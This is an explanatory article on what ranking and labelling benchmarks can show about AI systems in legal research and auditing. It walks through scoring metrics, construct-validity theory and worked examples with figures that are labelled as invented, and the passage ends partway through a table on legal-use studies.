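# What ranking and labelling benchmarks can show about AI in legal and audit work

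## How legal and audit work becomes a ranking or labelling test

Researchers compare AI systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with recorded answers. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, benchmarks in law and auditing often take one of two forms. In a retrieval task, the system ranks or selects documents, and researchers score the result against a recorded list of relevant ones. In a classification task, the system assigns each item one or more labels from a fixed set, such as "compliant" and "in violation". *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes both as decision tasks, distinct from tasks in which the system writes text.

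Lawyers and auditors usually produce advice, court filings or opinions on a company's accounts, and they answer for that work afterwards. They are seldom asked for just a ranking or a label. Competence at their work is the construct, which is the ability a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. The benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Two ordinary jobs, one legal and one from an audit, show how much work lies between the construct and the score.

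### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant in Tennessee tells a lawyer that her landlord keeps entering her apartment without notice, and asks what she can do.

The lawyer begins with the facts. According to CALI's *The Research Process*, a textbook chapter for American law students, this means learning who the parties are, what their relationship is and whether any facts are obviously missing. Here, the lawyer does not yet know what the lease allows, whether a pipe had burst or whether the landlord admits the visits. The lawyer also has to find out how soon the tenant needs an answer and what she wants, because claiming money and getting out of the lease may depend on different law.

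The lawyer next frames the research by settling which jurisdiction's law applies, which court would hear a dispute, and what single question the research has to answer. The lawyer then usually starts with treatises and other commentary, moves to the statutes and decisions that bind that court, and turns to persuasive decisions from elsewhere only if the binding ones run out.

CALI calls weighing the material "perhaps the most time-consuming and challenging piece" of the process. The lawyer reads each authority and checks it in a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it. The American Association of Law Libraries' *Principles & Standards for Legal Research Competency* (2013, revised 2020) include recognising differences in the weight of sources and dealing with contradictory authority. One decision, the controlling precedent,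 may outweigh all the others because the court has to follow it. Identifying it takes legal judgement, and an ethics opinion of the North Carolina State Bar leaves that determination to the lawyer for each tribunal. The determination matters because, under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, a lawyer must tell the court about known controlling authority directly against the client if the other side has not, as the ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains.

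No single sign shows that the lawyer can stop researching. The Boston College Law Library's *Basic Legal Research Process* gives a rule of thumb, to stop when the same few sources keep turning up, but warns against stopping too soon. CALI's *Hold 'em, Fold 'em, Walk Away or Run*, a lesson on when to stop, teaches that cost and deadlines also matter. The lawyer may also have to return to an earlier step, for example by calling the tenant when a decision depends on a fact the lawyer never asked about.

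If the dispute reaches court, someone has to sign for the conclusion. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal contentions or that there is a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. More generally, to certify work or a system, including an AI system, is to give others a warranted assurance, which they may rely on, that it meets a stated standard.

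### A check of what customers owe

Now suppose a listed company reports that its customers owe it $40 million. The auditor has to decide whether investors can rely on that figure. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) governs the usual method, which is to ask the customers. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of American public companies; the standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.)

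The auditor first considers how the figure might be wrong, such as whether the company recorded sales too early or invented a customer, and designs the requests around that risk. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, a summary of the standard, the auditor selects the items, sends the requests and receives the replies. This makes sense because company staff who handled the requests could write the replies themselves. Some requests call for a reply only if the customer disagrees. According to the notice of the standard from the SEC, the US securities regulator, these are not sufficient evidence on their own. A customer who doesn't reply may agree with the figure or may not have opened the request. The auditor can also directly access information held by a knowledgeable outside source, according to the Federal Register order approving the standard.

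Suppose the auditor writes to 30 customers. Twenty-four agree with the company's figure, two give lower ones and four don't answer. Each lower figure needs an explanation, which could be goods still in transit, a disputed invoice or a sale that did not happen. For the four that don't answer, the auditor uses other procedures, such as tracing later payments to the bank. The auditor stops when the evidence is enough for the risk, and concludes either that the balance is fairly stated or that the company must correct it. The audit firm then signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

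### What the test builder settles in advance

*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 532 queries on Canadian case law. Its example query concerns a tenant whose landlord entered without notice. To make such queries, the researchers gave a language model a court decision and a user persona, and prompted it to write a question that the decision could answer. Law students and a paralegal then supplied answers grounded in case law. A lawyer starts with a client's problem, which may have no good authority behind it, whereas each original query comes from a decision known to answer it.

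Other benchmark builders take the correct answers from citations. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, LePaRD supplies the passage before a quotation in an American judgment, and the system must find the quoted case. COLIEE supplies a whole Canadian decision and scores the search for the cases it cites. Citations are attractive because they provide answers for more queries than any team of lawyers could annotate; LePaRD has 4.3 million. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) describes Chinese case-retrieval benchmarks in which systems rank past judgments against a set of facts.

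Where people do write the answer key, their disagreements have to be turned into numbers. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents a ranking test built from 14,469 rules and other normative acts of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, the country's public audit body. Four of the court's own auditors graded about 20 documents for each of 46 queries as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). Nobody told them what the person searching wanted, which a lawyer or auditor facing an ambiguous request would ask. The researchers defend this choice as closer to real search, where users type a few words and explain nothing. On 18% of the query-document pairs, one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2. For the query "rules of procedure", for example, one auditor may accept every act that amends the court's rules, while another accepts only the rules themselves. The researchers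 averaged the grades and rounded, so two 0s and two 2s become a 1, a grade that none of the four auditors chose.

*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly converts the checking of accounts into a test. American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format in which every figure has a machine-readable tag. An official taxonomy lists the permitted tags and how they relate. The benchmark has 1,102 items built from these filings. In one task, the model lists the tags that do not fit the taxonomy. In another, it receives two accounting concepts and chooses one of three labels for the error in how they are related. In the last, it extracts a reported number and calculates what the number should have been. The prompts address the model as an auditor and end with the instruction "No explanations."

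The labelling task presupposes an error of one of three types, so the model never has to decide whether anything is wrong. The answer key comes from the messages of an existing rule-based checker, which Wang and colleagues used a language model to parse, so a model scores well by recovering what a conventional program had already found. In the receivables example, a task of this kind can expose a mismatch between the company's $40 million total and its components. But if $5 million of that total is owed by a customer who does not exist, and the tags and sums are consistent, the evidence of fraud would come from posting the customer a letter to confirm the debt, not from anything in the filing.

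| Step | Ranking test on the tenant's question | *FinAuditing* tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | The query contains all of them | The filing contains all of them |
| Framing the question | The builder writes it | The prompt names the kind of error to look for |
| Finding material | Left to the system, in a closed collection | Left to the system, in the filing and taxonomy |
| Weighing it | Survives as the order of the list | Survives as the choice of tag, label or number |
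| Deciding when to stop | A cutoff, often ten results | A required output format |
| Concluding | Absent from the ranking | A list of tags, one of three labels, or two numbers |
| Answering for the conclusion | Absent | Absent |

In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined 140 papers on legal uses. Of the 24 studies that predicted court judgments, 23 treated the job as classification, typically with two possible verdicts. Studies of legal compliance usually required a yes or no answer, and only a minority allowed "unclear". LegalBench, a well-known collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, also scores answers largely by accuracy and F1 against a fixed key.

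An auditable proxy has fixed inputs, a published answer key and repeatable scoring, so an outsider can rerun the test and check the result, which nobody can do with the lawyer's telephone call to the tenant. The score can inform human oversight, which is review by a person with the information, competence and authority to correct or reject an AI system's output. That person can use the score to see where a system tends to fail, but it does not replace their review.

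### How the scores work

Most retrieval and classification scores start from two fractions:

Precision = relevant items returned ÷ all items returned

Recall = relevant items returned ÷ all relevant items in the answer key

A system can raise its recall by returning everything and its precision by returning only the safest item. F1 combines them so that neither trick pays:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

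In a classification task, the same formulas apply to each label separately, and an item counts as "relevant" if it truly has that label. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over all labels. A suffix such as @10 means only the first ten results count.

Precision and recall ignore order within the list. NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes account of it. Write g₁ for the relevance grade of the first document, g₂ for the second, and so on. Then:

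DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible ordering

The first document counts in full, the second at about 63% of its grade and the third at half. Dividing by the best possible value puts the score between 0 and 1. Some versions use 2ᵍ − 1 in place of g, which widens the gap between grades. A simpler measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), depends only on the position of the first relevant document. Each query scores 1 if that document comes first, ½ if second and ⅓ if third, and MRR is the average over queries. Scores vary considerably with the measure used. For the same rankings, the best keyword search in Fernandes and colleagues scored 0.19 on precision@10, 0.40 on recall@10, 0.39 on NDCG@10 and 0.55 on MRR.

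Take the tenant again. A search returns three cases. The first and third are relevant, each with grade 1, and they are the only relevant cases in the collection. The second is about police entering a suspect's home, a near miss of a kind that Zhao and colleagues saw when they tested a query about an ex-partner who kept coming into the user's house. The sums are short:

DCG = 1/1 + 0/1.585 + 1/2 = 1.5

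Best possible DCG = 1/1 + 1/1.585 = 1.631

NDCG = 1.5/1.631 ≈ 0.92

Precision is ⅔, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If one of the two relevant cases is the controlling precedent and the other is a trial court's decision from another state, swapping their positions in the ranking changes none of these figures. But a lawyer who reads only the top result would find the controlling precedent in only one of the two orderings.

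When NDCG fails to reward ranking the controlling case first, the fault is in the grades, and a benchmark builder could fix it by grading that case higher. If the controlling case is graded 2 and the other relevant case 1, NDCG is 0.95 with the controlling case first and the other third, but 0.76 with their positions swapped. Grades usually record something other than whether a case is controlling. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, define a relevant document as one that directly answers the query and contains the core information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation largely ignored the precedential value of courts.

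Measuring recall raises the separate question of how much a lawyer needs to find. Zhao and colleagues object to the "completeness assumption" that a correct answer must rest on all the relevant documents, because even lawyers would not read them all. They had legal annotators re-judge the retrieved documents for 30 queries. Many documents that had counted as errors turned out to be relevant, and NDCG rose substantially, although the order of the systems hardly changed. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for work on legal briefs, similarly reports that in over 75% of 80 reviewed failures, both of the leading search systems had found at least one case on the same topic as the one in the answer key.

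*CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims against precedent, is stricter and gives no credit below a minimum level of recall, on the ground that research missing most controlling precedents is "functionally useless". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the harm from missing a decision depends on which one it is. Plain recall counts every missed decision equally, even though the tenant may lose her case if the search misses the one that binds the court and is no worse off if it misses the ninth of ten that all agree.

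### What drops out

Every test simplifies, and the loss of a detail does not by itself make a score misleading. A system that ranks well on tidy queries may rank just as well on untidy ones. Whether it does is a matter for evidence, and these are the kinds of context whose absence needs testing:

- Missing or disputed facts. The landlord may deny the visits. Hu and colleagues observe that real cases often contain ambiguous, redundant or misleading information, which exam-style questions fail to capture.
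- The client's aims. A decision that helps a tenant break her lease may be no use to one who wants to stay.
- Deadlines and budgets. Ten results are ten results, whether the hearing is tomorrow or in the spring.
- Changes in the law. A test collection is a snapshot; the Brazilian one dates from July 2024. Good research applies the law in force at the time of the client's situation, as eCampusOntario's *Supporting the Legal Research Process Online* puts it, and that may be neither the newest version nor the one in the collection.
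- The option to ask for more. The lawyer can ring the tenant, the auditor can write to a customer again, and either can consult a colleague who knows the judge or the industry. Kelsall and colleagues point out that such knowledge is not always written down anywhere, which puts it beyond a system that works from text.
- The cost of each error. F1 counts a false alarm and a miss alike. In practice an irrelevant case wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time and a needless query to a customer wastes a stamp, while an invented customer whom nobody catches goes into the published accounts.

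## What validity theory requires before a score supports a claim about professional work

Psychologists and educational researchers studied what test scores can prove long before anyone tested language models. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) draws on the testing profession's Standards, which require evidence to support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A benchmark can therefore be called valid only for a particular interpretation and use, and the same score may support one claim but not another.

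Suppose a benchmark contains 500 short accounts of a landlord entering a tenant's home. Lawyers have labelled the entry in each account "lawful" or "unlawful", and a system gives the same label for 85% of them. Its developer says that the system is competent in tenancy law. A legal advice centre wants to use the system to sort enquiries, so that tenants whose landlords entered unlawfully see a lawyer first. The developer's interpretation of the score and the centre's proposed use of it need different evidence.

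### A network of predictions

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle, for example, can later compare their scores with how well they do the job. Legal competence has no such standard, because every possible measure of it, such as a lawyer's win rate or a supervisor's rating, is itself imperfect.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to test whether a score measures a trait such as anxiety. It places each construct in a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that relate constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be only statistical tendencies, but some of them must involve observations. Researchers then test an interpretation of a score by checking the network's predictions against what they observe.

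Their example is a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. A test of ambition should correlate somewhat with vocational aims, so the lack of correlation counts against the idea that X measures ambition.

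The same method turns "competent in tenancy law" into predictions about the 85%. Systems that do well on these items should also do well on another team's tenancy questions, and their scores should correlate more strongly with scores on those questions than with scores on geography trivia. Experienced housing lawyers should outscore first-year students. Editing an item so that the landlord was dealing with a burst pipe should change the system's label, but editing only the tenant's name should not. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people reach their answers. If students fail a mathematics test mainly because they misread the questions, a low score does not show that they are weak at mathematics.

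They wanted the result expressed as a degree rather than as a yes-or-no verdict, and showed how to set limits on it. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher's definition of creativity excludes. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable differences in scores have nothing to do with creativity. That leaves at most 84% that creativity could explain. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, the tentative lower limit is 36%.

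Failed predictions are harder to interpret, because when two tests of the same construct disagree, we cannot tell from the correlation whether the problem is in one of the tests, both of them, or the idea of the construct. People who define the construct differently will also draw different conclusions from the same data. For example, if an adviser thinks competence includes asking to see the lease and a developer does not, the adviser will not accept evidence that satisfies the developer.

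Psychologists have seldom met this standard. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The weaknesses that *Measuring what Matters* found in AI benchmarks have long existed in psychological measurement.

### Too narrow, or off target

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two main threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct.

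The tenancy benchmark underrepresents professional competence if every item supplies the facts that decide it. A system that never detects a missing lease term gets the same 85% as one that would request it.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. A system that answers "not lawful" loses marks if the scoring script accepts only "unlawful". A system gains unearned marks if the word "emergency" appears in nearly all the lawful items and almost none of the others, because it can then label items by checking for that word. It also gains unearned marks if its developer trained it on text that contained the test items, a problem known as data contamination.

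Whether a difference is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that also demands a lot of reading. The reading distorts the score as a measure of knowledge, but it belongs in the test if the test is meant to predict performance in a job that needs both. A housing lawyer has to extract the facts from a client's rambling email, so a system that cannot find them has failed at part of the job. Messick also warns that realistic simulations of work are especially prone to irrelevant differences, because a rich context contains many clues, some of which may have nothing to do with the skill.

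Adding up a benchmark's items into one total also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, as Messick points out in the case of an algebra placement test. If 400 of the tenancy items are routine and 100 involve an emergency, a system can score 85% overall by getting 96% of the routine items right but only 41% of the emergencies, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

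### From the score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned these concerns into a procedure. In his argument-based approach, anyone relying on a score lists each step from the test to the conclusion and the assumptions behind it, then looks for evidence that those assumptions hold. Kane's usual steps are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring converts the system's answers into the 85% figure, on the assumption that the lawyers' labels are right and that the script reads the answers correctly.

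Generalization leads from these 500 items to others of the same kind. If the items are 500 independent draws, chance leaves a 95% margin of about three percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.031

But the builder may have written ten versions of each of 50 stories. If the system gets all the versions of a story right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is only 50, and the margin of error is about ten points.

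Extrapolation is the inference from how the system performs on benchmark items to how it would perform with the tenants who contact the centre. Callers leave things out and get dates wrong. Adding another thousand items without these problems would not show how the system handles them, so the evidence has to come from outside the benchmark.

The decision step goes from performance to a policy. Even if the system is right about 85% of callers, the centre has to compare it with whoever sorts the enquiries now and consider the harm each mistake could do, since a tenant with a good claim who is placed at the back of the queue may miss a deadline.

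Kane asks for more evidence when a claim is more ambitious. A developer who claims only that one system beat another on these 500 items needs evidence for little more than the scoring step, while the centre needs evidence for all four steps.

### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks over both Messick and Kane's approach and the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account. For Borsboom, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by measurement, as when a thermometer measures temperature because heat makes its mercury expand.

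Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study how models work internally have mostly found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. A defender of Borsboom can accept this and conclude that developers should stop claiming to measure reasoning in machines. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because words for capabilities help people describe and predict what models do. Borsboom also insists that no correlation, however large, establishes validity. Freiesleben replies that a causal structure would produce correlations, so a benchmark still has to show them.

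Kane's approach is criticised for offering little help in working out what a test measures. A developer could defend every inference from a "legal reasoning" score without saying clearly what "legal reasoning" means. Freiesleben notes that Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network. Freiesleben proposes that benchmark builders start with a network and then write the tests. For reasoning, they could borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. If the scores contradict the network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

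That theory describes human minds, and Freiesleben accepts that it may need revision for machines. Law presents a further difficulty because the profession's lists of what a competent researcher does, such as the law librarians' standards, give no basis for predicting which abilities should correlate.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) works within Kane's approach and takes no position on what reasoning is. A law firm can find out how often its memos contain errors without deciding whether the model used to write them reasons. A well-supported network also would not show whether the firm's lawyers catch those errors.

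The two authors disagree less than they seem to, because they have different claims in mind. The tenancy developer claims competence, so it needs a network to support that claim. The advice centre needs an argument about its own callers, and it needs a network only if that argument relies on the system's "competence". Freiesleben allows for this, and expects that people will need Kane's tradition as well as networks when they consider the legal and ethical consequences of using scores.

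### Testing whether scores converge and discriminate

Researchers can check a network's predictions about correlations with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the simplest form:

x = Lf + e

For one system, x is the list of its scores on p tests, and f is a shorter list of its k abilities, or factors. L is a table with a row for each test and a column for each ability. Its entries, called loadings, show how strongly each test depends on each ability. The term e covers anything peculiar to a single test, such as confusing instructions. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the pattern of scores across many systems.

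Suppose the tenancy test has a loading of 0.8 on one factor, another team's tenancy test has 0.7 and a tax-law test has 0.1. If the scores are standardised and the tests share only this factor, the correlation under the model is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the two tenancy tests and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 between the first tenancy test and the tax test. The tenancy tests converge because both depend strongly on the same factor, and they discriminate from the tax test because it depends on that factor only weakly. If the tax test also had a loading of 0.8, all three tests would converge, and there would be no justification for calling the shared factor "tenancy law".

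Kearns fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. Scores on almost all the tasks correlated with one another. In the basic statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19. Language models with more parameters, the adjustable values commonly counted to measure a model's size, also tended to score higher on that factor, and size accounted for about 47% of the variation in those factor scores. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.

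To correct this, the thesis uses a model in which size influences the abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This model produces three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. However, Kearns got almost the same split from the curve alone, without including size. The single dominant factor may therefore be due as much to the basic model's assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability as to size.

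The structure found in benchmark scores may also change over time. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which the main component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering arrived.

None of Kearns's tasks is legal, but the same reasoning applies to legal benchmarks. High correlations between them are weak evidence of legal ability unless someone also shows that their scores correlate less strongly with scores on non-legal benchmarks. The method also needs scores from many systems, so a firm that has bought one product cannot use it to check that product.

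### When two sound studies do not add up

Even a score with good evidence of this kind is several studies away from finished work. A developer tests the model, a software company tests the product built on it, and a law firm tests its own reviewers. Reynolds's central principle, which he published in July 2026, is that support for two inferences does not automatically support their combination. Let Warr(C) mean that the evidence for inference C is sufficient for the intended use, and let C₂ ∘ C₁ mean drawing C₁ first and then C₂ from its result. Then:

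Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not together imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

One reason is that the studies may never meet. To expose this, Reynolds records each study in five fields and compares them. His own illustration sets a benchmark beside a study of a firm's work:

| Field | Benchmark study | Study of the firm's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named version of a model | The model with its search index, prompts and lawyer review |
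| Population | New items from the benchmark's templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's log |
| Conditions | The test's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer to an item | A substantive defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both studies are about "legal tasks", and they differ in every field. Each difference calls for its own evidence before anyone can join them.

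Reynolds gives a case in which two true findings mislead. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a database. Suppose the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark could not have revealed this, because it supplied the texts. The lawyers' check for invented citations would not reveal it either, because a missing case leaves no citation to check. Both findings remain true while a fifth of the final memos are defective. Vendors drew a similar unsupported inference when they advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools searched trusted databases. Later testing contradicted that claim.

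### When the studies match and the prediction still fails

Matching all five fields is not enough. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft (defective or sound) and Z the state of the final document after review. Within one population of systems and requests,

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The chance of the final outcome, given the benchmark score, is a sum with one term for each possible state of the draft. Each term is the chance of that state given the score, multiplied by the chance of the outcome given both the state and the score.

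A developer may know P(D | B), the rate at which systems with a given score produce defective drafts. A firm may know P(Z | D), the rate at which defects survive review. But the equation requires P(Z | D, B), the rate at which defects survive review in drafts from systems with that score. The firm's figure can safely replace it only if the score adds no information about the final outcome once we know whether the draft is defective, a condition called conditional independence. Reynolds suggests this condition might fail because the errors of high-scoring systems may be more fluent, and reviewers are more likely to trust fluent errors.

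An invented example shows how much damage the substitution can do. As its higher benchmark score predicts, System A produces fewer defective drafts than System B, 10% against 30%. Each system writes 1,000 drafts, and the same lawyers review all of them under the same instructions. The lawyers catch 30% of A's defects, which are mostly missing cases, and 97% of B's, which are mostly invented citations.

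| Invented figures | System A | System B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective drafts | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 30 | 291 | 321 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 97% | about 80% |
| Final defect rate predicted from the pooled catch rate | 2.0% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| True final defect rate | 7.0% | 0.9% | 4.0% |

The pooled catch rate gives the right total for the two systems together, 79 surviving defects in 2,000 documents. But it is badly wrong about each system and puts them in the wrong order. A firm that relied on it would choose A, whose finished work has nearly eight times as many defects as B's, even though the benchmark predicted draft defects correctly and the study of reviewers measured the average catch rate correctly.

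Reynolds agrees that "defect" was too coarse an outcome, and that separate records of missing cases and invented citations would have exposed a mismatch. He regards finer records as the remedy, but they are possible only if the original studies kept the distinction, so he wants developers to preserve the result for each item and not just an average. Averages can hide large changes in the scores on individual items. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark items. In the median comparison, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point, while the scores on individual items moved by nearly seven points on average.

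### The Ontario employment-law case

Reynolds works through a full hypothetical case with invented figures. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering an assistant that searches a legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The group would use it only to answer whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable.

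The group tests the assistant on 200 past requests of each kind, each from a different client file. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities for every request before the assistant starts writing, so that the answer key does not depend on what the assistant finds. A memo has a substantive defect if a citation cannot be traced to a source, if a cited passage does not support the point attached to it, or if an authority on the list is missing. The group also plants similar but irrelevant cases near the top of the assistant's search results and has it draft every memo a second time.

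The group sets its rule in advance. It will treat a use as supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of final memos that are defective is below 3% and no dead citation remains after review. It will treat the use as defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or a dead citation remains, and as unresolved in all other cases.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on final defects | Dead citations after review | Result |
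|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

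One defective memo in 200 is a rate of 0.5%, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a true rate of 2%. A second defect raises the upper bound on the true rate above 3%, and the group then can't tell whether the assistant is good enough.

The case also shows why the group has to keep the two kinds of request apart. With ordinary search results, review cut the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 on termination clauses, but only from 52 to 18 on reasonable notice. Pooling the two kinds of request would have given 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, which is more than nine times the rate for termination clauses and about half the rate for reasonable notice.

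The evidence supports the result only for termination-clause memos from this version of the assistant, reviewed with this procedure. The group would need to test again if it changed the model or database index. To decide whether to adopt the assistant, the group still has to weigh the lawyers' time, confidentiality and its professional duties. The group itself chose 3% as the most error it would accept.

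Few firms could afford all this, and Reynolds does not present it as a minimum. A smaller firm could check some closed files and run the assistant alongside its ordinary work for a while, if it accepts a narrower and more conditional approval.

### Extending a benchmark claim or replacing it

The Ontario result does not depend on the developer's benchmark score. The group tested one assistant, whose underlying model had the same score for all 400 requests, so the score could not explain why some memos failed and others did not. Reynolds uses the term "replacement" for this use of direct evidence from the workplace instead of an inference from the benchmark.

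Reynolds calls extending the benchmark claim "composition". To do this, the group would need a different study that ran several systems with different benchmark scores on the same requests and checked whether the higher scorers produced fewer defects. Reynolds distinguishes both from convergence, in which several studies bear on the same claim but none supplies a premise for another.

The Ontario result would stand even if the benchmark score had been poor, so a vendor who described the test as local confirmation of a high score would be wrong. Reynolds sees a possible use for the score earlier, in choosing which systems to test locally. That may help a firm with little time.

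Reynolds concedes that much of this is already in Kane's work. Kane expects the whole argument to be coherent and complete, and he wrote that a "chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds writes that Kane's framework has room for every assumption at the joins, and that his own principle does not fill a gap in it. But he argues that the rule about the weakest link presupposes a chain. Developers, vendors and law firms usually produce their evidence in separate studies, and someone later assembles it into an argument. The first thing to check is therefore whether the pieces form a chain at all, and Reynolds's audit is a procedure for checking this.

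That is a fair defence of the procedure, but Reynolds has not yet shown that it works. He proposes testing whether evaluators who use the audit detect more failures than evaluators who do not, but reports no such trial. He considers filling in and comparing the five fields largely clerical, but in the two-system example all five would have matched. Only someone who knew how the lawyers reviewed drafts would have thought to ask whether they overlook missing cases more often than invented ones.

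## Reviews of published benchmarks, and how their authors limit their claims

Reynolds asks for evidence at every step between a score and a finished piece of work. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports that most benchmark papers supply little of it. The reviewers began with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used keywords and a language-model filter to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining articles, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence given.

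Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query in response to a plain-English request. Exact matching, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the key, contributed to the score in 81.3% and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little help in judging whether a lead is due to chance. Evidence of validity appeared in 53.4%, but that category was broad enough to include papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

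The review also reports that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. But in 119 cases the reviewers had judged the benchmark itself realistic, and only 23 papers made an actual comparison. Such a comparison might check a model's score on medical exam questions against its usefulness to doctors, and it provides the evidence needed to extrapolate from a benchmark to real use. The reviewers found the claims consistent with the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Problems were more common at an earlier step, when authors turned a loosely defined ability such as reasoning into tasks.

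All these percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently, and on average they agreed 68.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated a statistic called Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers. Guessing gives a kappa of about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The average kappa was 0.524, which is moderate agreement. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined what it measured, reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time, so κ = 2 × 0.537 − 1 ≈ 0.07, barely better than guessing. They agreed least, at 31.7%, on how closely the tasks resembled real use. The "fewer than 10%" figure comes from that question, so it is rough, but most benchmarks would still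 use simplified tasks even if the true share were three times as large.

None of this is specific to law or auditing. The review left out specialist venues and may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### How legal uses became tasks

To review AI in legal work, Kelsall and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for papers published since March 2023. For each of their 140 papers, they recorded the legal use and the tasks used as proxies for it. A paper can count under several tasks.

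| Legal use | Most common tasks, with the number of studies |
|---|---|
| Predicting judgments | Classification 23, reasoning 6, text generation 5 |
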